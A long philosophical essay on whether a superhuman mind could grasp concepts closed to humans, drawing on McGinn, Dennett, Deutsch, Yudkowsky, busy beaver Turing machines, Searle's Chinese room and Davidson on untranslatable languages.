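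There might also be more than one threshold. Language removed whatever stops a goldfish, but it may not have removed every obstacle that minds can meet. Hanson himself granted in September 1998 that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours.

Experiments on animals can at least show whether the known threshold is as sharp as Hanson's reply requires. If abstraction is all or nothing, an animal should either lack it or be able to extend it indefinitely, and counting is a good test. Ai, a chimpanzee whom Tetsuro Matsuzawa and colleagues trained in Japan, learned to match numerals to numbers of objects, but each new numeral took her about as long to learn as the one before. Children also start slowly, spending months on "one", then "two", then "three", but at about the age of four they realise how counting works and can apply it to every number word they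 know. Ai seems never to have realised this, which is the kind of difference Hanson's reply requires.

Evidence from a parrot complicates the comparison with animals. Alex, an African grey who worked with the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could already name the number of objects in sets of up to six when he learned the names of the numerals 7 and 8 and their place in the order. Without further training, he correctly named sets of seven and eight objects. He had worked out what the new numbers meant from their position, as children do, though he went no further than eight. If more animals can do this, the threshold will look steep but gradual.

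Evidence of this kind can strengthen or weaken the claim that humans differ from other animals in the relevant way, but it can't show whether another threshold lies above us, because no animal tested so far is above it.

### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

Some philosophers defended limits on human understanding while relying less heavily on the comparison with goldfish. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. One of his favourite examples is that rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they cannot form the concept of a prime.

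Vlerick (2014) stresses that believers in closure are making a strong claim. A mystery in Chomsky's sense is something humans cannot know even in principle. What Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday is not a mystery in this sense, because anyone could understand the answer even though nobody will ever find it out.

Chomsky expected mysteries largely because of his work on language. Children learn the grammar of their language from a limited and untidy sample of sentences. He inferred that their brains favour certain kinds of grammar from the start, and that this bias must also make other kinds hard or impossible to learn. He thought scientists might depend on a similar bias, arriving at good theories from thin evidence because human minds consider only a small range of hypotheses. If so, it would be a matter of luck whether the truth about a given subject fell inside that range.

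An experiment on language suggests a way around such biases. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that no known language uses, such as putting the word for "no" at a fixed numerical position in the sentence. The volunteers learned both. But as they improved, Broca's area, a part of the brain important for grammar, became more active only with the real rules. They seem to have learned the invented rules much as they would have solved a puzzle. If one part of the mind cannot take something in, another part may still be able to learn it, though more slowly and with less pleasure.

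Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, generalised the claim in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In his terms, a mind is epistemically bounded if its built-in structure limits which truths it can come to believe. He thought this was hard to avoid, because anything that has beliefs, unlike a brick, must have some mental structure, and it is hard to see how any structure could avoid ruling out some beliefs. Fodor is best known for arguing that much of the mind consists of specialised modules, but he expected even a completely general-purpose mind to be bounded.

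Vlerick argues that constraints on a mind do not imply closure, because people who make this inference confuse a representation with the thing it represents. An atlas may illustrate this. Its pages are flat, and no single page can show the whole round Earth without distortion. Yet an atlas with notes on how the pages join can contain all the information needed to work out the distance between any two cities. The flatness limits how the atlas represents the Earth but not which facts about the Earth it can represent. To infer closure from constraints, Fodor would have to name something that no combination of human representations can capture.

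### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), tried to name one. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, but it presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, even though electrons exist. On this view, unlike Hanson's, the ability to represent things comes in many degrees and kinds.

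McGinn's example was the link between the brain and consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain, which he called P, explains how brains produce experience, but argued that humans have no way to grasp it. Introspection makes people aware of pain or the colour yellow but never shows them how these depend on nerve cells. Looking into a brain reveals shapes and processes in space, and McGinn could not imagine any spatial property that would let people understand why the brain is conscious.

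That leaves inference. Scientists often discover things they cannot see by asking what would explain the things they can. McGinn answered that the concepts people reach this way resemble the evidence they started from. People got the idea of a molecule, for instance, by thinking of ordinary objects and imagining much smaller ones. Explaining physical evidence about the brain takes only more physical concepts. Since consciousness does not appear in that evidence, nobody trying to explain the evidence will ever need P.

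McGinn also used the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. A general theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, so anyone who understood it would understand what a bat experiences. But people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so they cannot understand the general theory. McGinn took this to refute the idea that a rational mind can extend its reason to every concept. The bat's experience may be simple, but reasoning harder doesn't help people understand it. If knowing what an experience feels like counts as having a concept, then some concepts are certainly closed to humans. Bats already have those concepts, though, so having them doesn't require more intelligence than humans have.

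The main argument is weakest in its assumption about inference. Physicists have introduced concepts that resemble nothing anyone has observed. In quantum mechanics, for example, the wave function of two particles is defined on a space of six dimensions, three for each particle. McGinn also thought that mathematical concepts did not depend on perception or introspection. He used this to imagine a mind, perhaps God's, that could solve the problem because its concepts of brains and experiences did not depend on them either. He did not explain why humans, who already form mathematical concepts, could not use them to make any progress on the problem.

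Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, notes that McGinn himself admits that the closure thesis presents an intuition rather than a proper argument. Critics therefore can't refute it by rejecting a premise, though they can still object to its ambiguous terms, its naive empiricism and its poor fit with the history of ideas. McGinn's own paper discusses one episode from that history, John Locke's seventeenth-century belief that the true science of matter would always be beyond us because our ideas of matter depended so closely on our senses. McGinn conceded that Locke now seems to have been wrong, but thought he was right to insist that our faculties might not be able to solve every problem.

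Fodor was only half convinced when he reviewed McGinn's papers in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*). He observed that pessimists generalise from a long record of failure, while optimists remember that hopeless problems have sometimes "turn[ed] inside out" when somebody had a good idea. He thought it clear only that nobody had yet had one about consciousness. He also found little comfort in McGinn's assurance that consciousness was natural and only seemed miraculous to us, because he could not see how an explanation that only God could understand differed from no explanation.

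Even if McGinn is right, his example may not belong in the high beyond. He distinguished relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Elementary arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos, since humans can do it. McGinn said he would not be surprised if the link between brain and consciousness was absolutely closed, in which case no superhuman mind would have an explanation to give. He also denied that a large increase in general intelligence would help. He thought our descendants would remain stumped, however big their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection, and the same would apply to a superhuman mind. The comparison with goldfish suggests that greater intelligence makes closed problems solvable, but McGinn thinks it wouldn't do so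 for his best example.

### Questions without answers

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought that science could explain consciousness, pointed out in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that a monkey can't understand a question about electrons any more than it can understand the answer, so the question doesn't baffle it. Humans understand questions about consciousness and free will well enough to have argued about them for centuries. The monkey is therefore no precedent for McGinn's view that humans can understand a question but are closed to its answer.

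Dennett also thought the theory of language made closure harder to defend. Chomsky and Fodor had celebrated people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If people can understand all of them, they should be able to understand the ones that state the best solution to the problem of consciousness. But even if people could read the solution and follow it, they might not grasp it.

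McGinn's 1989 paper had already given examples of creatures that see a problem they cannot solve. Children are often in that position, but they grow up, so a better example would be something like the people the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined, who stay at the mental level of nine-year-olds all their lives. McGinn also described a mind in which every idea had to copy something it had perceived, as David Hume believed human ideas did. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, but it might notice that water freezes and wood burns, and be permanently puzzled about why. This shows that the combination Dennett finds suspicious is at least conceivable, though not that any animal has ever had it.

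In a 2016 paper whose abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'cognitive closure'*, the philosopher Erhan Demircioglu defended the comparison with animals, which lack language, by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. He argued that Dennett's objection, which Uriah Kriegel had also raised, does not affect the argument from non-linguistic closure in animals. Chomsky's rat may illustrate this, since it cannot put the question of the maze into words but encounters the problem every time it takes a wrong turning.

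Dennett's objection is strongest against lists of supposed mysteries, such as McGinn's, which also came to include free will and the self, because humans can already ask about everything on such a list. But the high beyond might consist of answers to questions nobody has thought to ask, and in that case Dennett's example of the monkeys weakens his objection. If a closed mind doesn't notice what it is missing, then the fact that humans notice nothing missing isn't evidence that they are open to everything. Vinge suggested in 1998 that people might not recognise a superhuman intelligence as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature.

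### Closed to a truth or merely uncomfortable with it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of conflating two limits. A mind is representationally closed to a truth if it cannot form a correct theory of it. It is psychologically closed if it could have the correct theory but could not grasp it intuitively. McGinn aims to show that humans are representationally closed to the link between brain and consciousness, but Vlerick and Boudry think his arguments concern only psychological closure, so we might be able to write down the right theory and still find it baffling.

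The criticism fits McGinn's argument about perception well. He invites readers to think of a visible property of the brain that would remove their feeling of mystery, and predicts that they will fail. This tests their feelings, and Newton's law of gravitation would have failed the same test in 1687. Many of the best-informed people in Europe found it unintelligible that the Sun should pull on the Earth across empty space, but they could still use the law to derive the planets' orbits.

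McGinn had considered a similar suggestion, that people might already have the explanation and fail to recognise it because they know the brain through perception and their experiences through introspection. He replied that if God gave us P, he did not believe we would still be puzzled. This commits him to the view that the true explanation would feel like an explanation if we could have it, and the reaction to Newton makes that doubtful.

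A person can grasp a concept without finding it obvious, so psychological closure alone would not put a concept in the high beyond. But grasping a theory takes more than representing it correctly. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction therefore allows for theories that humans could represent and use but never grasp. Those theories would lie in the high beyond even though humans were not representationally closed to them.

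In *The End of Science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis argue that people can overcome many of their limits by extending their minds with tools. They distinguish what a brain can do alone from what it can do with supports such as writing, diagrams, mathematics, instruments and other people. Since people can combine these supports in endless new ways, we can infer little about the limits of science from the limits of the unaided brain. Vlerick had similarly complained in 2014 that defenders of closure mistake the limits of the unaided mind for those of the aided mind.

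Sarah Boysen's experiments with chimpanzees in the 1990s show what a support can do. A chimpanzee had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. The sensible choice was the smaller dish, but the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals the animals had already learned, they pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. The numerals helped by removing the sight of the food, not by making the chimpanzees cleverer.

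The definition of the low beyond already allows the human supports of this kind, so the three authors are right that a limit on unaided brains proves nothing about the high beyond. It is less clear that their supports always help a person grasp a theory, since some, such as a computer that just prints the answers, only let the person use it.

The authors then shift the burden of proof to the defenders of each alleged mystery, who they say should show that no possible combination of supports would bring us closer to a solution. Nobody could show that, because nobody can survey all the combinations. It is fair to ask this of McGinn, who claims to know of a particular case. But someone who thinks only that the high beyond probably contains something need not name anything in it, and could equally ask the authors to prove that some combination will always work.

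### Quantum mechanics as a test

Quantum mechanics is a good test of these ideas, because people have complained for a century that nobody understands it. One of its strangest predictions concerns a simple game. Two players agree on a plan and go into separate rooms. In each room, a referee tosses a coin, shows it to the player and asks for a yes or a no. If both coins are heads, the players win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer.

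Suppose their plan fixes each player's answer to heads and to tails. To win whenever at least one coin is tails, they must make all four answers the same, but then they lose when both coins are heads. So no plan can win in more than three of the four equally likely cases, or 75 per cent of the time. According to quantum mechanics, they can win about 85 per cent of the time if they also share a pair of entangled particles and each uses the coin to choose which measurement to make on their own particle, although no signal passes between the rooms. In 2015 a team in Delft played a version of this game between laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent.

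Human intuition does not help us understand this, and even physicists disagree about what happens in the rooms. Some think a measurement in one room instantly affects the particle in the other. Others think every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the world, and others think the theory is only a guide to what an observer should expect.

Yet physicists have no trouble applying the idea to new cases. In 1991 Artur Ekert used correlations of this kind to design a way for two people to share a secret key and detect anyone listening in. Physicists can also derive the winning rate of about 85 per cent from the rules of the theory, but they cannot agree on why those rules hold. Newton, in the same position with gravity, declined to guess at the cause of his law. Einstein explained it more than two centuries later as an effect of curved space and time. If nobody can grasp a theory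 without knowing why its basic rules hold, then nobody grasped gravity in 1700 either, and humans still went on to understand it better.

The example therefore supports Vlerick and Boudry against anyone who concludes that an idea is closed to us because it baffles us. McGinn put some of the more arcane parts of quantum theory perhaps just inside the limits of what humans can understand, and a defender of closed minds could take the struggle over its meaning as a sign that those limits are near. Such examples are also a biased sample, because humans invented quantum mechanics, relativity and the geometry of 200 dimensions, so these ideas could hardly have been closed to every human. A superhuman mind could produce a concept that no human had thought of, and our success with our own inventions is a much weaker reason to expect that we could learn it.

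## The argument that a general mind can understand anything

The universality thesis implies that humans can understand whatever any other mind can. Most of its supporters take the idea of universality from the theory of computation, where it has an exact meaning.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares. Each square is blank or holds one of a few symbols. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For every combination of state and symbol, a table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next, or an instruction to stop.

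A Turing machine needs only one state to add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A child who had never heard of binary numbers could follow the same rules with a pencil and a rubber.

Turing argued that machines of this kind can do any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. He also designed a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and imitates that machine. Universal machines can be very simple. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin designed one with four states, six symbols and only 22 rules. Anyone who can follow those 22 rules can imitate any computer, given enough paper, and this suggests an argument that the high beyond is empty:

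1. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation.
2. Every mind is a computation, including a superhuman one.
3. So a person could carry out all of a superhuman mind's thinking, including whatever its understanding consists of.
4. Anyone who can carry out that thinking can understand what the mind understands.

Most people on both sides of the dispute over the high beyond accept that minds are computations. They disagree mainly about whether carrying out a computation is enough for understanding. Some philosophers and scientists deny that minds are computations. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks human mathematicians do something that no computation can.

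### Sullivan, Deutsch and Egan

*PHIL* (Sullivan 1996), a post to the Extropians list, comes closest to these four steps. Damien Sullivan thought that people, or many of them, could act as universal Turing machines. He compared a human and a Power, one of the superintelligences in Vinge's novel, to a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about four thousand times as much memory, but both are computers. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no reason to believe that anything was that far above us. He concluded that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he called this thesis very vague and said he might never know if he was wrong.

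In the same post, he admits that there could be ideas "we don't have the memory to hold the parts of", so his thesis, too, assumes enough time and memory.

Ten days later Sullivan explained why dogs are different. A dog's mind would not arrive at human thought even if it ran for a billion years, because he took it to be like the many Turing machines that can never imitate a universal one. He accepted that universality might make no practical difference between a person and a brain a thousand kilometres across, but held that we could in principle simulate such a brain and so understand its inventions.

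Dogs are a bigger problem for Sullivan than this suggests. A border collie named Chaser learned the names of 1,022 toys, so a trainer could conceivably teach a dog 22 rules for moving tokens. Yudkowsky pointed out in 1998 that a dog might learn to do this without understanding anything. With enough tokens and time, the dog could carry out every computation that Sullivan could. If that were all understanding required, the dog could understand calculus. Sullivan may have felt that understanding required something more, since in another post he leaned towards "a vague idea" of universal machines that were also self-aware.

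The physicist David Deutsch relies on a different premise. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers. Part of his case comes from physics. In the 1980s he described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could simulate any finite physical system. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about Deutsch, reports that he uses the universality of computation to argue that machines can think like people. It objects that his proof seems to concern quantum computers rather than the kind Turing described. This matters little here, because a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. The bigger problem is that showing a machine could do whatever a human mind does doesn't establish the universality thesis, which is that a human could understand whatever a machine does.

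Deutsch fills the gap by arguing that people understand something by creating an explanation of it, through guessing and then criticising their guesses. Pupils must do this too, because a teacher can't transfer an explanation directly into their minds. Deutsch thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that there is no higher grade. If a person runs short of speed or memory, computers can supply more. He compares the ability to other systems that became universal in a single jump, such as written numbers. Roman numerals grow unwieldy as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write every whole number.

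The dog example isn't an objection to this version, because moving tokens by rule isn't explaining anything. But nobody has proved that human guesses can reach every explanation, whereas we can prove that ten digits are enough to write every whole number. A system can be unlimited without being universal, just as someone who writes down even numbers will never run out of new ones but will never write 7. People might likewise go on creating new explanations for ever and still miss some that another kind of mind could find.

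The science-fiction writer Greg Egan made a more cautious case to the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said that humans have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with anyone else who has mastered abstract reasoning. His 1988 Amiga, he said, could do any calculation his 2008 iMac could, if he was patient enough to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that "something broadly similar" was true of minds. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation might think faster and know more facts, but they would use the same general-purpose tools, and humans could understand what they said, given patience and "a very large notebook".

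Egan uses computers as an analogy, but his premise is that abstract reasoning has one basic set of tools and that humans already have it. He gives some support for this in a later extract (Blackford 2010, in *Aurealis interview 2009*), where he says that scientists and mathematicians thinking about "advanced" concepts are mostly doing fairly simple things with ideas that most people have never met. That is probably true, but those concepts, like quantum mechanics, are human inventions, so they are a biased sample.

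One reader of the 2009 interview objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Egan can reply that earthworms have never mastered abstract reasoning. Another reader made an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a person has to keep enough of a complicated relationship in mind at once to understand it, and a notebook doesn't increase how much a person can keep in mind.

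### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky had already called Sullivan's claim "flat wrong" in 1998 on similar grounds, which he named the complexity barrier. He asked readers to consider a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> states can produce. A person with unlimited paper and time could carry it out step by step. But the human brain has only about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so he argued that it could never represent the behaviour of the whole process.

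Such processes exist because only finitely many machines have fewer than a quintillion states, and together they can produce only finitely many outputs from a blank tape. There are infinitely many possible outputs, so some must need a larger machine.

To see how large the description of such a machine would be, suppose it uses two symbols and has *n* states. Its table has 2*n* entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. In each entry the machine either stops or writes one of the two symbols, moves left or right, and enters one of the *n* states. Each entry therefore has 4*n* + 1 options, and there are (4*n* + 1)<sup>2*n*</sup> possible tables. For five states the formula gives 21<sup>10</sup>, or 16,679,880,978,201, which is the number of five-state machines that *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports.

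A table with a quintillion states has two quintillion entries, each of which takes about 62 bits to write down. That is about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits in total, enough to fill some 15 million one-terabyte drives. To memorise the table, a person would have to store more than a million bits in every synapse. Reading it at one state a second, without sleep, would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

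No human could learn this table, and a larger mind might not understand it either. By assumption, no smaller machine produces the same output. If a rule generated most of the table, someone could use it to build a smaller machine, so there can be no such rule. (About half the bits only record how the states are numbered. A better notation could drop them, but no notation could save much more.) A mind with a million times our memory could store the table and look up any entry, but its explanation of why state 48 moves left could not be much shorter than the table itself.

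Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that a larger mind could store more, which nobody doubted, but not that it would grasp anything we couldn't.

However, a body of knowledge can be impossible to shorten and still have parts that explain one another. Medicine is a little like this. No short law yields all the facts about the human body, but a doctor who knows many of them can explain why a drug for the heart damages the kidneys. A superhuman science might contain a quintillion independent facts, far too many for any person to learn. But if each explanation used only a handful of them, a teacher could select those facts and a human could understand the explanation. However large the science was, humans would fail only if they had to consider a very large number of facts at once.

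### Short programs that resist explanation

Yudkowsky doubted that superhuman minds would use anything as large as a quintillion states. He made the stronger claim that they could write short programs that humans could read but not understand. We might fail to understand even an abstract model with a few dozen parts, he wrote, if too many of its properties interacted on too many levels, which he called causal density. He gave no example. Some very small Turing machines come close to what he described, although nobody designed them to be difficult.

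They come from a problem that the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem is to find S(*n*), the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states and two symbols can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. Machines that never stop are ignored. A machine that takes S(*n*) steps is called a busy beaver.

The instruction table of a five-state Turing machine fits into 44 bits, less than six letters take up in a text file. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, someone had to show that every one still running after that many steps would run for ever. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state problem, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

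Blanchard and colleagues proved it using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. General methods worked for all but 13, which each needed their own proof. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps and then settles into a repeating pattern. Another, Skelet #17, fitted no previously identified family of behaviour.

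*Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024) proves that the machine never stops. It uses an earlier contributor's description of the machine, which replaces the tape with a list of whole numbers. The list starts as (0, 2, 4, 0) and changes according to a few rules. The Coq version of the proof is almost 7,000 lines long. In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the five-state proof for another proof checker, covering every machine except Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). Others finished those two within two weeks.

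So a 44-bit program can be extremely hard to understand, but people managed it once they found a better description. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim, though five states may be too few to settle the question.

The six-state problem remains unsolved. On 30 October 2026 BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once. Antihydra, the best known of them, is easy to describe. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, dropping any fraction: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It also keeps a score that rises by two for each even number and falls by one for each odd number, and it stops if the score ever drops below zero.

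Anyone can understand what the Antihydra machine does, but nobody has proved whether it stops. If odd and even numbers came up at random, like coin tosses, the score would rise by one for every two numbers on average. Once it reached 1,000, the chance that it would ever fall below zero would be less than one in 10<sup>209</sup>. Mathematicians therefore expect Antihydra to run for ever. But the numbers are not random, and there may be no deeper reason why the score stays positive, in which case a superhuman mind would have no explanation to give us.

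Other limits on what people can prove about small machines would also apply to superhuman minds. Programmers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF cannot prove this. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 somebody using the AI model GPT-6 Astra announced a 256-state machine of this kind for ZF with one added axiom. A superhuman mind that reasoned only from these axioms could not prove that either machine runs forever. A mind that trusted stronger axioms could prove more, and whether its knowledge lay in the high beyond would depend on whether it could show a human why those axioms were true.

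Seven chaotic six-state machines that nobody has connected to any known mathematical problem are better candidates for Yudkowsky's claim. A superhuman mind might know why one of them never stops and be unable to explain it to anybody. But nobody knows whether such a reason exists, and the list of undecided machines is shrinking quickly. It had 1,064 entries before August 2026. In mid-August, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor called mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 machines, and the September newsletter credits much of the next month's progress to AI. A person who accepts such a proof because a program has checked it knows that the machine runs for ever, but may still not understand why.

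### Carrying out a computation without understanding it

Even if humans can follow any program step by step, they do not live long enough to follow many steps. If each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses passes on one signal a second, a person working out one signal a second with a pencil would need about three million years to simulate one second of thought. Fifty years without sleep would cover 16 millionths of a second. The definitions allow the person to use a computer, but then the computer would do the simulating.

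More time might not help. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers.

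Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program. Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not know what the characters meant. His critics could say that the man's head would then contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

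Neither side's view supports the universality thesis, because both agree that the man who answers questions in English doesn't understand Chinese. If the critics are right, a person who simulated a superhuman mind on paper would produce superhuman understanding, but the system would have that understanding, not the person. Yudkowsky made a similar point about ordinary minds when he wrote that if he worked through all of another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

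A supporter of the thesis could suggest that the person with the pencil ask the simulated mind for lessons. That might work, but only if the mind could give an explanation the person could grasp, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

An example from the 1996 exchange shows what a successful explanation might look like. The day after Sullivan's first post, Yudkowsky asked whether someone without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, could understand an Escher picture. This person could not visualise a flat space or even remember what seeing was like. Yudkowsky answered that they could understand the picture, though "only intellectually", by working out what each part implied for the others.

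M. C. Escher's *Ascending and Descending* shows monks climbing a staircase that runs round the four sides of a roof and joins up with itself. A teacher could tell the blind person that each step is higher than the one before. The person would work out that, after a full circuit, the first step had to be higher than itself, and would know why nobody could build the staircase. If the teacher then described Escher's *Waterfall*, in which a stream flows downhill and arrives back at the top, the person could say it was impossible for the same reason. By the definition used here, the blind person has grasped the impossibility without seeing what makes the pictures striking.

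Yudkowsky drew a more pessimistic conclusion. He thought Powers might casually invent things that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to understand even distantly, as if by tracing a visual cortex neuron by neuron. But the blind person in his example uses the heights of the steps instead of tracing neurons, which works because the staircase has a simple structure that doesn't depend on sight. Everything a superhuman mind perceives may have some structure that humans could reach in another way, but one example can't establish that.

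Being able to simulate a computation is not enough for understanding it, and it is also not necessary, since people can understand computations they could never carry out. In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. The number 2↑↑4 is a tower of four twos, each the exponent of the one below, which equals 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the value of another tower, one of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in ordinary notation. No one will ever run the machine to the end, but mathematicians know that it stops because they found rules that skip over vast numbers of steps at a time.

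### Notebooks, long lives and groups

Deutsch and Egan can give up the argument from simulation and argue instead that humans can find shortcuts, using paper and time to make up for limited memory. The strength of this argument depends on how well people can divide a problem into parts.

In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together. They asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but how strongly they prefer them may depend on whether the cake is chocolate or carrot, and that difference may depend on whether it has icing. The participants did worse with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance.

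Someone with a notebook could do better by drawing one graph for cakes with icing and another for cakes without, studying each separately and then comparing them. The notebook helps because the person can reduce each graph to a single idea and stop thinking about its details. People learn most difficult subjects this way. But if every detail of one part changes what every other part means, it may be impossible to reduce a part to a single idea. A supporter of the universality thesis has to assume that this never happens, or that people can always find a way round it. The history of science makes the assumption look reasonable, though that history only contains the problems people have solved.

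A longer life would help in the same cases. Someone who studied for a thousand years could learn twenty times as many parts as the definition allows, but might not be able to keep any more of them in mind at once.

Hanson claims that humanity as a whole has no limit on the complexity it can handle, and in one sense a simple calculation supports this. If all eight billion people now alive divided up Yudkowsky's quintillion-state table and each read one state a second, they would finish in about four years. But each person would have read only 125 million states and would know nothing about the rest, so nobody would be any closer to understanding the table.

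Sullivan's example of the Boeing 747 is a better case for Hanson. The aircraft has about six million parts, and its makers could apply what they knew to new cases. In the 1970s, engineers adapted a 747 to carry the Space Shuttle on its back, attaching struts to hold the Shuttle and adding tail fins to keep the aircraft stable. For each change, some engineer could explain why it was necessary. By that standard, a group of engineers can grasp a 747 even if no single engineer does.

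The group can do this because its members need to tell one another very little. An expert on airflow calculates how hard the air will push on a wing and gives the figures to an expert on structures, who can use them without knowing how to calculate them. Designers try to divide an aircraft into parts so that specialists can work this way.

When the division fails, the group may understand less than it thinks. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers let a new control system move the tail much further than they had first planned, but some officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. The system played a part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Everyone involved could have understood the danger if somebody had put the facts together for them.

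Skelet #17 can't be divided among people the way an aircraft can. Its table has only ten entries, but if ten people learned one entry each, none of them would know anything useful about how the machine behaves. Hundreds of people worked on the five-state problem and divided the machines and methods among themselves. According to Blanchard and colleagues, individuals or small groups typically made the discoveries and passed them on to the rest. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the right shortcut, and it can handle many more parts than one person can. But if an idea can't be divided, at least one person still has to be able to hold it in mind.

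## Whether a concept no human could grasp makes sense

Suppose a machine fills a notebook with symbols that nobody ever learns to read. The machine's owner thinks they express concepts beyond human understanding, and a sceptic thinks they are scribbles. To prove the sceptic wrong, it seems somebody would have to say what the symbols mean, and anyone who could do that would understand them. On this view, if no human could grasp a concept, nobody could recognise it as a concept. "The high beyond" would then be like "the largest whole number", a phrase that seems to name something but doesn't.

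### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), turned this worry into an argument. He was answering writers who believed in radically different "conceptual schemes", systems of concepts so unlike each other that neither could be translated into the other. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held this view of English and Hopi, a Native American language, and the historian Thomas Kuhn held something similar about scientists before and after a scientific revolution. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described the old sciences in modern terms. Their own readers could evidently understand both schemes. Davidson then argued that we cannot make sense of a scheme that really is out of reach:

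1. Concepts go with languages, so a system of concepts wholly unlike ours would belong to a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. To call something an untranslatable language, and not just noise, we need some test for language other than translation.
3. The best test available is truth. The sentences of such a language would be largely true but impossible to translate.
4. We do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translating it.
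5. So we cannot make sense of an untranslatable language, or of the concepts that go with it.

Davidson reached the third step by rejecting two popular ideas, that a language organises the world and that it fits our experience. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and a person told to organise the closet itself but leave the shoes and shirts alone would be baffled. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by picking out things in it, and if we can tell which things those are, we can start translating. A theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is a true theory, so the idea of fitting experience adds nothing to the idea of truth.

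Davidson's fourth step used a rule from the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory account of truth for German must yield, for every German sentence, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of the statement translates the German sentence. If a language could not be translated, we could never fill in the second half, and we would not know what we meant by calling its sentences true.

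We might learn of an untranslatable language through a chain of minds, each vouching for a slightly cleverer one. Davidson considered a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated its words correctly. This objection is weak if we have talked to Saturnians for years without any trouble.

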